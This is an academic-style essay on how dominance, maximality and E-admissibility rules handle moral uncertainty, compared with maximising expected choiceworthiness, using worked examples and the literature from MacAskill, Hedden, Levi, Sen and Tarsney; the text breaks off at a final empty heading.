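# Dominance and maximality rules as minimal responses to moral uncertainty

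## Moral uncertainty and what a decision rule has to assume

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters, how much it matters, and what people owe one another, whereas empirical uncertainty is about the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If Alice wonders whether the nets will reach the children, or whether they work, her uncertainty is empirical and better information would remove it. Even if she knew all such facts, she might still not know whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. More facts about bed nets won't settle that, but she still has to decide what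 to do with the £20.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts how Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century about what someone in Alice's position should do. Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and allowed an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The modern debate grew rapidly after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and much of it is a search for a decision rule, a procedure that uses an agent's options and her moral uncertainty to determine which options she may choose. Some rules rank every option. The dominance rule and the maximality rule do much less. Roughly, they exclude an option only when some other option is better however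 the open moral questions are resolved, and they let the agent choose among the rest.

### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

In this literature, a moral theory is a view that ranks, or partly ranks, an agent's options by the strength of the moral reasons for each. It can be a whole system, such as utilitarianism, the view that one ought to produce as much welfare as possible, or a single claim that bears on the choice, such as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for it on that theory. An agent's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. For example, Alice might have a credence of 0.3 in a demanding view of what she owes to strangers and 0.7 in a lenient one.

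Some theories only rank options. Any numbers in the right order represent such an ordinal theory equally well, so 3, 2, 1 carries the same information as 1000, 2, 1. Other theories also measure the gaps between options on an interval scale, so that it makes sense to claim that A exceeds B by five times as much as B exceeds C. Temperature is a familiar example. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero point and the size of a degree, but a rise that was twice as large as another remains twice as large. Similarly, if the function CW represents an interval-scale theory, then so does k·CW + c, for any positive number k and any number c. Some theories also leave some pairs of options unranked. Two such options are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

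Some moral theories may not measure how much worse one action is than another. The encyclopedia notes that Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and contains no claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A purely ordinal theory ranks them in that order but can't express that the second is a little worse than the first while the third is a great deal worse. The paper calls this absurd, and doubts that a rational person could give such a theory any credence at all. The two observations are compatible, because a theory can imply that one action is a lot worse than another without implying that it is ten times worse. A good deal of ordinary morality probably works this way,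 but such rough comparisons still don't supply the numbers that a calculation needs.

### The formula and its inputs

The best-known complete rule (a rule that ranks every pair of options, if only as equal) borrows from the standard treatment of empirical risk. A gambler can value a bet by averaging its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies the same averaging to moral theories. For an option A and theories numbered 1 to n, with p for the credence in each theory:

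EC(A) = p₁·CW₁(A) + p₂·CW₂(A) + … + pₙ·CWₙ(A)

The rule is to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) contains a convenient test case. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, at 100. If Susan splits the drug, each survives at 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she divides her credence equally between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's.

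| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug wins clearly, although it is the best option on neither theory.

To get that answer Susan needed four inputs, one of which was a list of theories. The sum barely changes if she splits one theory into two nearly identical versions and divides its credence between them, but a theory she never thought of gets zero weight.

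She also needed precise credences. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as numbers for convenience and expect most of their approach to work with vaguer ones, but they concede that an agent with imprecise credences would have to depart from the formula. There is also reason to distrust exact figures. In research they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. That research used questions with checkable answers, and nobody can measure accuracy about ethics in the same way.

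The remaining inputs are measurable gaps within each theory and an exchange rate between the theories' units. MacAskill and Ord say explicitly that without both, an option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule does not apply. The exchange rate is easy to miss in Susan's case because the table already assumes that a unit of human welfare is worth the same in both columns. Suppose instead that one unit in the second column is worth k units in the first. Splitting the drug ranks highest for every k between 1/48 and 24.5, so Susan can be very vague about the exchange rate and still know what the formula requires of her. Each theory's credence and exchange rate enter the sum only as a product, so it is often simpler to merge them into a weighting, which is a set of non-negative numbers, one per theory, that sum to 1.

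### Why the exchange rate is in dispute

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. Such a comparison seems natural for Susan's two theories because they differ only on whose welfare counts. It does not seem natural for many other pairs, including the usual example, in which the two theories look just as similar.

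Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of happiness in them, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the present average is x, the policy raises total happiness from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, a gain of 6 billion x, and lowers average happiness by x/2. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, maximising expected value across the two theories favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view (odds of about twelve billion to one), a result Hedden thinks is crazy.

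Hedden argues that multiplying the average view's numbers by a large constant would not stop one view from swamping the other, whatever the constant. For a given fall in average happiness, the average view would still outweigh the total view when the increase in population is small, and the total view would outweigh the average view when the increase is large. The constant determines where the switch occurs, and nothing in either theory settles where it should be.

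The total and average views rank worlds identically whenever the number of people stays the same, but this agreement does not settle which multiplier to use when comparing them, because each population size suggests a different one. Among worlds of 6 billion people, every gap in total happiness is 6 billion times the gap in average happiness, which suggests a multiplier of 6 billion. With that multiplier, an agent should reject Hedden's policy if her credence in the average view is above two thirds. Among worlds of 24 billion people, the same reasoning gives a multiplier of 24 billion, and she should reject the policy if her credence is above one third. An agent who is split evenly between the two views should therefore adopt the policy if she calibrates on the world before it and reject it if she calibrates on the world after it.

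A more general argument for scepticism is that if k·CW + c represents a theory as well as CW does, the size of the theory's unit is a choice of notation, so it is meaningless to ask whether one theory's unit is larger than another's. *The Hard Problem* likens such comparisons to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument proves too much, because people seem to make these comparisons all the time and to understand each other when they do. For example, killing animals is a far more serious wrong if they have rights in the way that humans do than if they don't. They add that a few hard pairs can show only that some comparisons fail. They also note that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who have studied total and average utilitarianism at length, lean towards accepting the swamping in that case.

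The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three families of methods for setting the exchange rate between theories. The first calibrates theories on a value they share. This works for comparing a theory on which only welfare matters with one on which beauty matters too, but it gives no obvious help in comparing utilitarianism with Kantianism. The second posits a universal scale of choiceworthiness on which every theory places its options, though critics doubt that rival theories use the same scale. The third uses statistical methods to rescale each theory's numbers so that they have, for example, the same range or variance, which is meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

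The statistical methods can be applied most widely. MacAskill and colleagues defend one of them, equal variance, as a fallback for theories that can't be compared, but they deny that it reveals how theories really compare. They also show the problem with a simple version that equalises ranges. Their example uses utilitarianism for humans only and utilitarianism for all sentient creatures, with an animal life worth half a human one. If the best available world holds 100 humans and 800 other animals, the narrower theory has 100 units at stake and the wider one has 500. The humans are worth 100 units on both theories, but equalising the ranges divides the wider theory's values by five, so the humans are then worth only 20 units on that theory.

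The sceptics' strongest claim, that no two theories ever compare, looks too strong to me or to anyone who finds Susan's table intelligible.

 The weaker claim survives: for many pairs of theories there is no agreed exchange rate, and no agreed method for finding one.

### Contested premises

An assumption counts here as a contested premise if a rule needs it and informed people reasonably dispute it. This definition is somewhat imprecise, since "informed" and "reasonably" both call for judgement, but it doesn't cover every assumption that someone denies. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar distinction. Hardly anyone doubts that killing an innocent adult is wrong, other things being equal, and high confidence in that claim seems fine. On many other moral issues, they write, "equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree", and they take this as a reason for each side to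 be less sure.

By this standard, the exchange rate in Hedden's case is a contested premise, and so is any exact credence in the average view. The averaging is also open to dispute. Lara Buchak has argued that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse possibilities, and MacAskill and colleagues say they would accept a risk-weighted version of their rule if hers is the right account of empirical risk. Every rule for moral uncertainty also assumes that such uncertainty bears on what a person ought to do. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Hedden deny this. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about morality. Since all the rules share the assumption, it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

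Alice can live with contested premises because she fills in her own credences, bears some of the consequences if they are unreasonable, and can change her mind later. A committee writing a hospital's protocol for scarce drugs, or a company building an AI system that will advise millions of users, must instead fix a rule in advance for many people. The exchange rate they pick will govern choices made by or for people who reject it, often without their knowing that it is there. Any error in the rate will bias every decision in the same direction. And a patient who loses out because of a number she has good grounds to dispute has a complaint that she wouldn't have if every reasonable number gave the same verdict.

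So a designer has reason to use few contested premises and to be most careful about those that change verdicts. A rule needs some premises, because without any it would exclude no options. The dominance and maximality rules seem like a sensible compromise. The dominance rule uses no credences or exchange rates, and the maximality rule uses a range of weightings instead of a single one. As a result, both exclude fewer options. But someone still has to choose which theories to include and, for the maximality rule, where to set the limits of the range, so it is unclear whether a rule that decides less also assumes less.

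## The two rules stated exactly, with a worked example

How much a minimal rule assumes depends on its exact wording, and an example shows which differences in wording matter. A charity has money for one project and is unsure between two moral theories. T1 counts only human welfare, and T2 counts only the health of wild ecosystems. The charity has four options, shown with their values on T1 and T2 in that order. Option A is to build a clinic (10, 0), and option B is to restore a wetland (0, 10). Option C is to do a modest amount of both (4, 4), and option D is the same mixed project with a less efficient contractor (3, 3).

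### Dominance

Write CWᵢ(X) for the choiceworthiness of option X on theory i. Dominance comes in two strengths:

- Y strictly dominates X if CWᵢ(Y) > CWᵢ(X) for every theory i.
- Y weakly dominates X if CWᵢ(Y) ≥ CWᵢ(X) for every theory i, and CWᵢ(Y) > CWᵢ(X) for at least one.

In words, a strictly dominant rival is better on every theory, while a weakly dominant one is at least as good on every theory and better somewhere. The dominance rule excludes an option if any rival weakly dominates it. (Both definitions take for granted that each theory ranks the two options, so theories that leave some pairs incomparable need separate treatment.)

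The dominance rule removes only D, which C strictly dominates. A is the best option on T1 and B is the best on T2, so nothing dominates either of them. C survives because A is worse than C on T2 and B is worse than C on T1. The rule would still remove only D if A were worth 10,000 on T1, since C would still be better than A on T2. Dominance uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options, so the result doesn't reflect whether one theory has far more at stake.

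Weak and strict dominance can differ when an option ties with its rival on some theory. Suppose the charity has another option, A−, which is to build the clinic on a site where the work would damage a pond, with values (10, −1). A weakly but not strictly dominates A−, since the two options are equally good on T1 and A is better on T2. The dominance rule excludes A−, which seems right, because no theory under consideration gives a reason to choose the site with the pond.

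### Maximality

To exclude more than this, a rule has to trade the theories off against each other. For a weighting w, made up of weights w₁ to wₙ, an option's weighted total is

V(X, w) = w₁·CW₁(X) + … + wₙ·CWₙ(X)

With two theories, a single number w is enough to set the weights: T1 gets w and T2 gets 1 − w. A then has a total of 10w and B has 10(1 − w), while C and D have totals of 4 and 3 for any w.

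| Option | w = 0.3 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| B (0, 10) | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Let W be the set of admissible weightings, meaning those that the agent, or whoever designs the rule for her, has not ruled out. The maximality rule is then:

Exclude X if and only if there is a rival Y such that V(Y, w) > V(X, w) for every w in W.

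Suppose W contains every weight w on T1 from 0.3 to 0.7. D is eliminated because C has a higher total at every weight in W. A and B survive, since A has a higher total than B when w is above 0.5 and a lower one when w is below 0.5. C also survives, because A beats it only when w is above 0.4 and B beats it only when w is below 0.6, so neither beats it across the whole range.

If the charity can narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, neither A's total nor B's falls below 4.5. Both then beat C under every admissible weighting, so only A and B survive. If the charity settles on exactly 0.55, A wins with 5.5 against 4.5 for B. In general, C survives as long as W includes some weight of 0.4 or less and some weight of 0.6 or more.

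Maximality compares options at each weighting separately, rather than comparing their ranges of totals. Between 0.3 and 0.7, A's total runs from 3 to 7 and A−'s from 2.3 to 6.7. The ranges overlap almost completely, but A is ahead at each weighting, so maximality excludes A−. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls the rule that compares whole ranges interval dominance, and proves that it never excludes an option that maximality keeps.

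With two theories, applying maximality only requires comparing options at the two ends of the range, not at every w in W. The gap between two options changes at a constant rate as w changes, so a rival that is ahead at both 0.3 and 0.7 is ahead everywhere in between.

### How a range of exchange rates becomes a range of weightings

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 might look like doubt about which theory is true, but it can arise when the charity's credences are perfectly exact. Suppose it has a credence of ½ in each theory, and one unit of choiceworthiness on T1 is worth r units on T2. Measured in T2's units, the expected choiceworthiness of X is ½·r·CW₁(X) + ½·CW₂(X). Dividing by ½(r + 1) makes the weights sum to 1 without changing the order of the options, and the weight on T1 becomes

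w = r / (r + 1)

For a charity evenly split between the theories, an exchange rate of 3/7 gives w = 0.3, and an exchange rate of 7/3 gives w = 0.7. If the charity accepts any exchange rate between these two, w ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the example.

The options illustrate what accepting such a rate would mean. T1 favours the clinic over the wetland by 10 of its units, and T2 favours the wetland by 10 of its own. The charity refuses to say which difference is larger, but it rules out either being more than 7/3 times the other.

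When the credences are not equal, it helps to work with odds. If p is the credence in T1, then

w / (1 − w) = r · p / (1 − p)

so vagueness in the credence and vagueness in the exchange rate multiply. A charity whose credence in T1 lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and whose exchange rate lies anywhere from 2/3 to 3/2, ends up with weights from about 0.31 to 0.69. Neither range seems very wide, but together they are enough to keep C. On the other hand, a charity that is 90% confident in T1 and accepts any exchange rate from 3/7 to 7/3 has weights from about 0.79 to 0.95, and for this charity only A survives.

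Weights also have meaning only relative to the units used for each theory's values. If someone rewrote T1's values ten times larger, so that A became (100, 0), the same exchange rates would correspond to weights from about 0.04 to 0.19 instead of 0.3 to 0.7. The verdicts would not change. A designer who picks a weight of 0.5 because it looks neutral is therefore still choosing an exchange rate between the theories.

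### Two readings of "worse under every weighting"

People often say that minimal rules eliminate an option only if it is worse under every weighting. This leaves open whether the same rival must be better each time. Whatever the weight on T1, either A or B has a total of at least 5 and so beats C. C should therefore be eliminated if the rival may change from one weighting to the next, but kept if the same rival must be better throughout.

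Letting the rival change gives a stricter rule, E-admissibility. The difference shows up in the order of two phrases:

- Maximality: X survives if, for every rival Y, there is a w in W such that V(X, w) ≥ V(Y, w).
- E-admissibility: X survives if there is a w in W such that, for every rival Y, V(X, w) ≥ V(Y, w).

Under maximality, an option must do at least as well as each rival under some admissible weighting, but the weighting can differ from rival to rival. C, for example, does at least as well as A at 0.3 and B at 0.7. E-admissibility requires the option to be best, or tied for best, under at least one admissible weighting. No rival beats such an option under every weighting, so every E-admissible option also survives maximality. With only two options the rules always agree, because each option has only one rival.

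The names are also confusing. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) calls E-admissibility the liberal rule, although Hans Herzberger had earlier used "liberal" for maximality. The maximality rule as defined above excludes an option only if the same rival beats it in every case, so it keeps C.

Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues against maximality with a case much like the charity's. An agent has no idea how probable two hypotheses are. One bet pays $55 if the first is true and loses $45 if the second is, another bet has these payoffs reversed, and she can also decline both and get nothing. Whatever the probabilities, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5, so declining is never best. Levi then makes each payoff $10 worse, so that a win pays $45 and a loss costs $55. Now declining is best whenever the first hypothesis has a probability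 between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility rules out declining in the first version and allows it in the second. Maximality allows it in both, because in each version no option beats another under every probability. In the charity's case, maximality would give the same verdict if C were worth (6, 6), although C would then be the best option for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Levi concludes that maximality discards relevant information about the size of the gaps between options. It does discard that information, but whether this is an objection depends on whether a choice among three options should follow from pairwise comparisons. Mogensen thinks maximality is preferable in this respect, because no fixed set of pairwise preferences can explain the verdicts of E-admissibility. Under that rule, C is permissible when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but impermissible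 when both are available. This pattern doesn't trouble Levi. He thinks that an agent who hasn't settled on one set of probabilities has no reason to choose as if she had a single ranking, but that she should still pick an option that is best according to some set of probabilities she takes seriously.

Mogensen also argues that only maximality allows people to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. But his cases consist of separate choices between two bets, and the rules agree when there are only two options, so it is hard to see how these cases could support either rule over the other.

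A better defence of keeping C starts from the case of Susan's drug, where splitting the vial was sensible although it was best on neither theory. Being best nowhere is therefore not a decisive objection when an agent is unsure between theories, and it is not obvious why it should become one when she is unsure between weightings. An agent who wanted the highest guaranteed total would choose C, because its total is 4 whatever the weighting, while A and B can each fall to 3. Troffaes proves that maximality always keeps an option with the highest worst-case total, once the dominance rule has removed what it can. E-admissibility may exclude such an option, as it excludes C here.

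### Tossing a coin

The case for C weakens if the charity can randomise. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, building the clinic on heads and restoring the wetland on tails. If a lottery's value on each theory is its expected value, the toss is worth ½·10 + ½·0 = 5 on both T1 and T2, so it strictly dominates C. Anyone who liked C because it is worth 4 whichever theory is true can get an expected value of 5 instead. Any lottery that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is also better than C on both theories.

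Troffaes gives a similar example, in which an option worth 2.35 however a coin lands is maximal although it is not best under any admissible probability. Choosing at random between two of its rivals, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, is worth 2.4 however the coin lands. He also shows that an E-admissible option can never be beaten under every weighting by a lottery over its rivals. If X is E-admissible, it does at least as well as each rival under some weighting. It then does at least as well as any lottery over them under that weighting, because a lottery's total is an average of theirs. When every lottery over the options is also available, maximality and E-admissibility coincide, provided that W is an unbroken range that includes its endpoints.

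How much the choice between the rules matters therefore depends on how often agents can randomise. Levi reports that Peter Walley, the statistician who did most to develop maximality, thought it reasonable to assume that they can. Levi regards cases where they can as the exception, and points out that if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between exactly two options.

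The assumption about expectations may also fail for moral theories. T2 might imply that there is something wrong with gambling on the fate of an ecosystem, and so value the toss at 3 instead of 5. The toss would then be worth (5, 3), with a total of 3.6 when w is 0.3 and 4.4 when w is 0.7, and C would survive. Whether C should be excluded therefore depends on what the charity can do and on what its theories imply about chance. A rule meant to assume little shouldn't answer these questions in advance, and maximality doesn't have to. If a coin toss is available and neither theory penalizes the gamble, the toss is listed as an option and excludes C in the ordinary way.

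### The two limits

Maximality contains both the dominance rule and maximising expected choiceworthiness as special cases, and the size of W determines where between them it falls.

Suppose first that every weighting is admissible, including those that put all the weight on one theory. Maximality then excludes X exactly when some rival strictly dominates it. To see this, write the difference between the totals of Y and X as

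V(Y, w) − V(X, w) = w₁·[CW₁(Y) − CW₁(X)] + … + wₙ·[CWₙ(Y) − CWₙ(X)]

If Y is better on every theory, every bracket is positive. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so at least one is positive, and the difference is therefore positive too. Conversely, suppose Y has the higher total under every weighting. For any theory i, one of those weightings gives i a weight of 1 and every other theory a weight of 0. The difference under that weighting is CWᵢ(Y) − CWᵢ(X), which must be positive, so Y is better on every theory.

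This limit keeps A−, the clinic that damages a pond. When T1 has all the weight, A and A− tie at 10, so A does not beat A− under every weighting.

If instead W contains every weighting that gives each theory a positive weight, then maximality excludes X exactly when some rival weakly dominates it. If Y is at least as good as X on every theory and better on one, Y's total minus X's is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of them positive, so Y wins under every such weighting. For the converse, suppose Y wins under every such weighting but is worse than X on theory i by some amount d. Let M be the most by which Y beats X on any theory, or 0 if it beats X on none. If theory i gets weight 1 − ε and the others share ε, Y's total minus X's is at most −(1 − ε)·d + ε·M, which is negative when ε is small enough. Y then loses under an admissible weighting, contrary to the assumption. So Y is at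 least as good as X on every theory, and it is better on at least one, because otherwise their totals would always be equal. This is the dominance rule, and it excludes A−.

At the other extreme, suppose only one weighting is admissible. The rule then excludes every option with a lower total than some rival, leaving only the options with the highest total. If the weighting comes from the agent's credences and exchange rates, each option's total is its expected choiceworthiness divided by a positive constant. Totals and expected choiceworthiness therefore rank the options in the same order, and the rule reduces to maximising expected choiceworthiness. E-admissibility does too, and *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes the same about both rules when a set of probabilities has a single member.

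Between the extremes, ruling out weightings can remove options but never bring one back, because an option that beats another under every weighting in W also beats it under every weighting in any subset of W. The rule also can't remove every option from a finite list. If Z beats Y under every weighting and Y beats X under every weighting, then Z also beats X under every weighting, so these relations can't form a cycle and at least one option must remain.

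### Sen, Levi and Walley

Much of this structure comes from economics. Economists had assumed either that the welfare of different people is fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall did, or that it is not comparable at all, as Lionel Robbins did. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that many ordinary judgements need only some comparability, and developed a continuum of assumptions between the two. He let the weights on different people's welfare vary over a set, and placed one state of society above another when it ranked higher under every weighting in the set. This method ranks more pairs of states than unanimity among the people does, and fewer than a utilitarian sum does. The maximality rule uses the same ranking, with moral theories in place of people.

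Sen also supplied the distinction that gives the rule its name. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, defines an alternative as optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and as maximal if no other is better. When w may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, A and B are both maximal and neither is best. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly better clinic worth (11, 0) would beat the wetland, but the wetland is still ahead when w is 0.3. Sen traces the distinction to the mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki, and applies it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't tell which of two haystacks is better. Either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey has good reason to eat from one of them without finding the best. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already stressed that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished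 judging.

E-admissibility comes from work on probability. Troffaes credits it to the statistician I. J. Good (1952) and to Levi, who studied agents who decline to settle on a single probability in a series of works beginning with *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Levi once accepted maximality for certain special cases, but after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld he came to hold that only an E-admissible option is ever permissible. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Walley instead treated maximality as sufficient for an option to be permissible. He interpreted a preference for Y over X as a willingness to pay something to have Y instead of X. His version of maximality also counts Y as better when it weakly dominates X, so it would exclude A− even if T1 could have all the weight.

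Levi and Walley were writing about uncertain facts. Their formulas apply unchanged to moral theories, but the interpretation differs. In a bet on a coin, the payoffs for heads and tails are on the same scale, so only the probability can be imprecise, and a statistician can narrow the range of probabilities by tossing the coin more often. The charity's weightings also contain an exchange rate between the theories' scales, which repeated trials can't narrow.

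## The case for deciding only what the theories jointly settle

An agent who can't narrow the exchange rate between two theories can pick a rate anyway, or she can act only on verdicts that hold at every rate she takes seriously. The first argument for the minimal rules is that picking a rate often means pretending to have grounds for it. Suppose the charity is evenly split between its theories and decides that one unit of human welfare is worth exactly 1.1 units of ecosystem health. It can then conclude that the clinic beats the wetland, but that verdict depends on the extra 0.1, which nothing in either theory or in the charity's beliefs supports.

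In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) suspects that most people who are unsure about the value of equality would still prefer an equal distribution of welfare to a grossly unequal distribution of a marginally larger amount. But hardly anyone has a view about precisely how much extra welfare would make up for the unfairness. He suggests that this needn't be a defect in people's intuitions, because there may be no fact for them to grasp. If he is right, it is accurate to leave the options in such cases unranked, since any ranking would be made up.

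### What each rule needs to know

All the rules need a list of moral theories. They differ in what else an agent has to supply.

| Rule | Within each theory | Credences | Exchange rates | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Order of the options | Only which theories have some credence | None | None |
| Maximality | Sizes of gaps, at least roughly | A range | A range | None |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Sizes of gaps, exactly | Exact | Exact | None |
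| Following one's most credible theory | That theory's verdicts | Which theory has the most | None | A way of counting theories |
| Borda scoring | Order of the options | Exact | None | A way of listing options |

The last two rules do without exchange rates, but they are less modest than dominance because each relies on an input that is easy to overlook. Borda scoring comes from voting theory, and MacAskill and colleagues use it for theories that only rank options. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results.

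Suppose the charity has a credence of ½ in each theory. On T1 the clinic scores 3, the mixed project 1, the same project with the inefficient contractor −1, and the wetland −3. On T2 the clinic and the wetland swap scores. The mixed project therefore wins with an expected score of 1, while the clinic and the wetland get 0. If the inefficient contractor withdraws, the three remaining options all tie at 0, so the mixed project's win depends on the presence of an option that nobody would choose.

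The rule of following one's most credible theory has a similar problem, because its verdict depends on how theories are divided. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 0.4 in a view that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. Then she learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The view that forbids the killing is now her most credible theory, so under the rule she should not kill, though she has learned nothing that bears on the choice.

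Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend following one's favourite theory, propose counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a case on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would make anyone's credence in her favourite theory tiny. In their example, an agent has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under the favourite-theory rule, she would follow utilitarianism even when its recommendation is wrong according to all 98 versions. The dominance rule doesn't have this problem, because its verdicts don't change when a theory is split into versions that rank the options alike.

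### A test for other rules

In his Oxford thesis, *Moral uncertainty and intertheoretic comparisons of value*, MacAskill (2010) introduced a Pareto Principle in the chapter where he rejects following one's favourite theory. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and MacAskill's principle applies this idea to theories instead of people. He defended it as "an important condition of adequacy on all choice-procedures", so a rule that violates it fails, whatever its other merits. His later book with Bykvist and Ord calls the condition Dominance. It requires every rule to rank an option above any rival that the option weakly dominates.

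The book supports this with an example in which Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case she has no reason to prefer either dish, but she has some credence that it does. MacAskill and colleagues think Jane would clearly be making a mistake if she chose the foie gras. They also use the example to argue against people who deny that moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do, since the mistake is hard to explain without mentioning Jane's uncertainty.

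The simplest version of following one's favourite theory fails this test because Jane's favourite theory permits both dishes, and so the rule does too. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore revised the rule so that when the favourite theory permits every option, the agent consults her second favourite, and so on. Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes without revision, because if A is never worse than B and sometimes better, every term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's, and at least one is larger. Borda scoring passes for the same reason.

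The best argument for dominance is probably that people who disagree about whether theories are comparable and whether credences should be exact still accept its verdicts. Some have changed their own rules to fit them. An agent who distrusts all the other inputs in the table can leave them out and still reach these verdicts.

### Required or merely admirable

Few people reject dominance, but Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, derives a surprising conclusion from it. Suppose an agent can spend $500 on a new television or give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people. She is sure that giving is either obligatory or supererogatory, which means good but beyond what duty requires. If giving is obligatory, she has more reason to give than to buy the television. If it is supererogatory, she may buy the television, but she still has at least as much reason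 to give. Giving is therefore more choiceworthy on one theory and no less choiceworthy on the other, so by dominance she must give, even if she is 99% confident that giving is optional.

The argument depends on counting all of the agent's reasons, including self-interested ones. Otherwise someone could accept that giving is morally better and still think buying the television is more sensible overall. Tarsney grants that some sacrifices are unreasonable. His example is Ned Flanders of *The Simpsons*, who sends a stranger off in his best suit and offers the master bedroom as well. But people don't think someone who gives away 5% of her pay cheque is being unreasonable. They think she has acted well overall, not just morally.

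A theory could also imply that the two options are incomparable, or that they are "on a par". Two options are on a par, in the sense proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang, when neither is better and they aren't equal, but a large enough improvement to either would make it better. Tarsney's principle doesn't apply to such theories, because a version that did would allow circular preferences. He argues that incomparability is implausible, since people readily judge that saving a drowning child matters more than a pair of shoes. He argues against parity by pointing out that people admire the generous giver without equally admiring her colleague who gives only the minimum.

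The evidence against parity seems weaker to anyone who suspects admiration tracks only moral reasons. A person can admire a colleague's generosity and still believe keeping the money would have been just as reasonable. Tarsney accepts that if the agent gives any credence to incomparability or parity, dominance alone can't require her to donate.

One possible objection is that the rule is too demanding because it turns so many optional gifts into requirements. Tarsney replies that morality may have to make allowances for human weakness, but that standards of rationality come from consistency, and there is no obvious reason why they should make such allowances. He also thinks the objection begs the question, since the agent is unsure whether morality should make them.

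A subtler difficulty comes from theories on which an agent can set some of her reasons aside. On these theories, if she buys the television, she sets aside her reasons to give, and the remaining reasons favour the television. So it is no longer true that, whatever she does, she has at least as much reason to give as to buy the television. Tarsney's final principle therefore assesses each option assuming she chooses it. This still favours giving. If she gives, she can be certain that her reasons support her choice, but if she buys the television she can't be certain of this, because she may not have had the power to set aside her reasons to give.

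The argument fails against the view that rational people may knowingly do what they have less reason to do. Someone more than 50% confident in that view should think the dominance principle is probably false. Tarsney replies that the view is implausible, because the claim that rationality requires people to do what they have most reason to do seems close to a conceptual truth. He also considers whether the dominance principle might bind people regardless of whether they believe it.

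In practice, the agent must keep giving until she thinks that giving more might not be for the best, all things considered. This is a weaker demand than Peter Singer's, which was to give until a further gift would harm the giver as much as it helped the recipient, but most people still fall well short of it. In a paper for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Sung reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about maximising expected choiceworthiness. She argues that once this rule takes all of an agent's reasons into account, it forbids most supererogatory acts and makes suberogatory acts (those that are permissible but bad) obligatory. She is criticising a different rule, but if the agent's own interests carry that much weight, they also cast doubt on Tarsney's premise that giving is never the less choiceworthy option.

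### What a rough exchange rate adds

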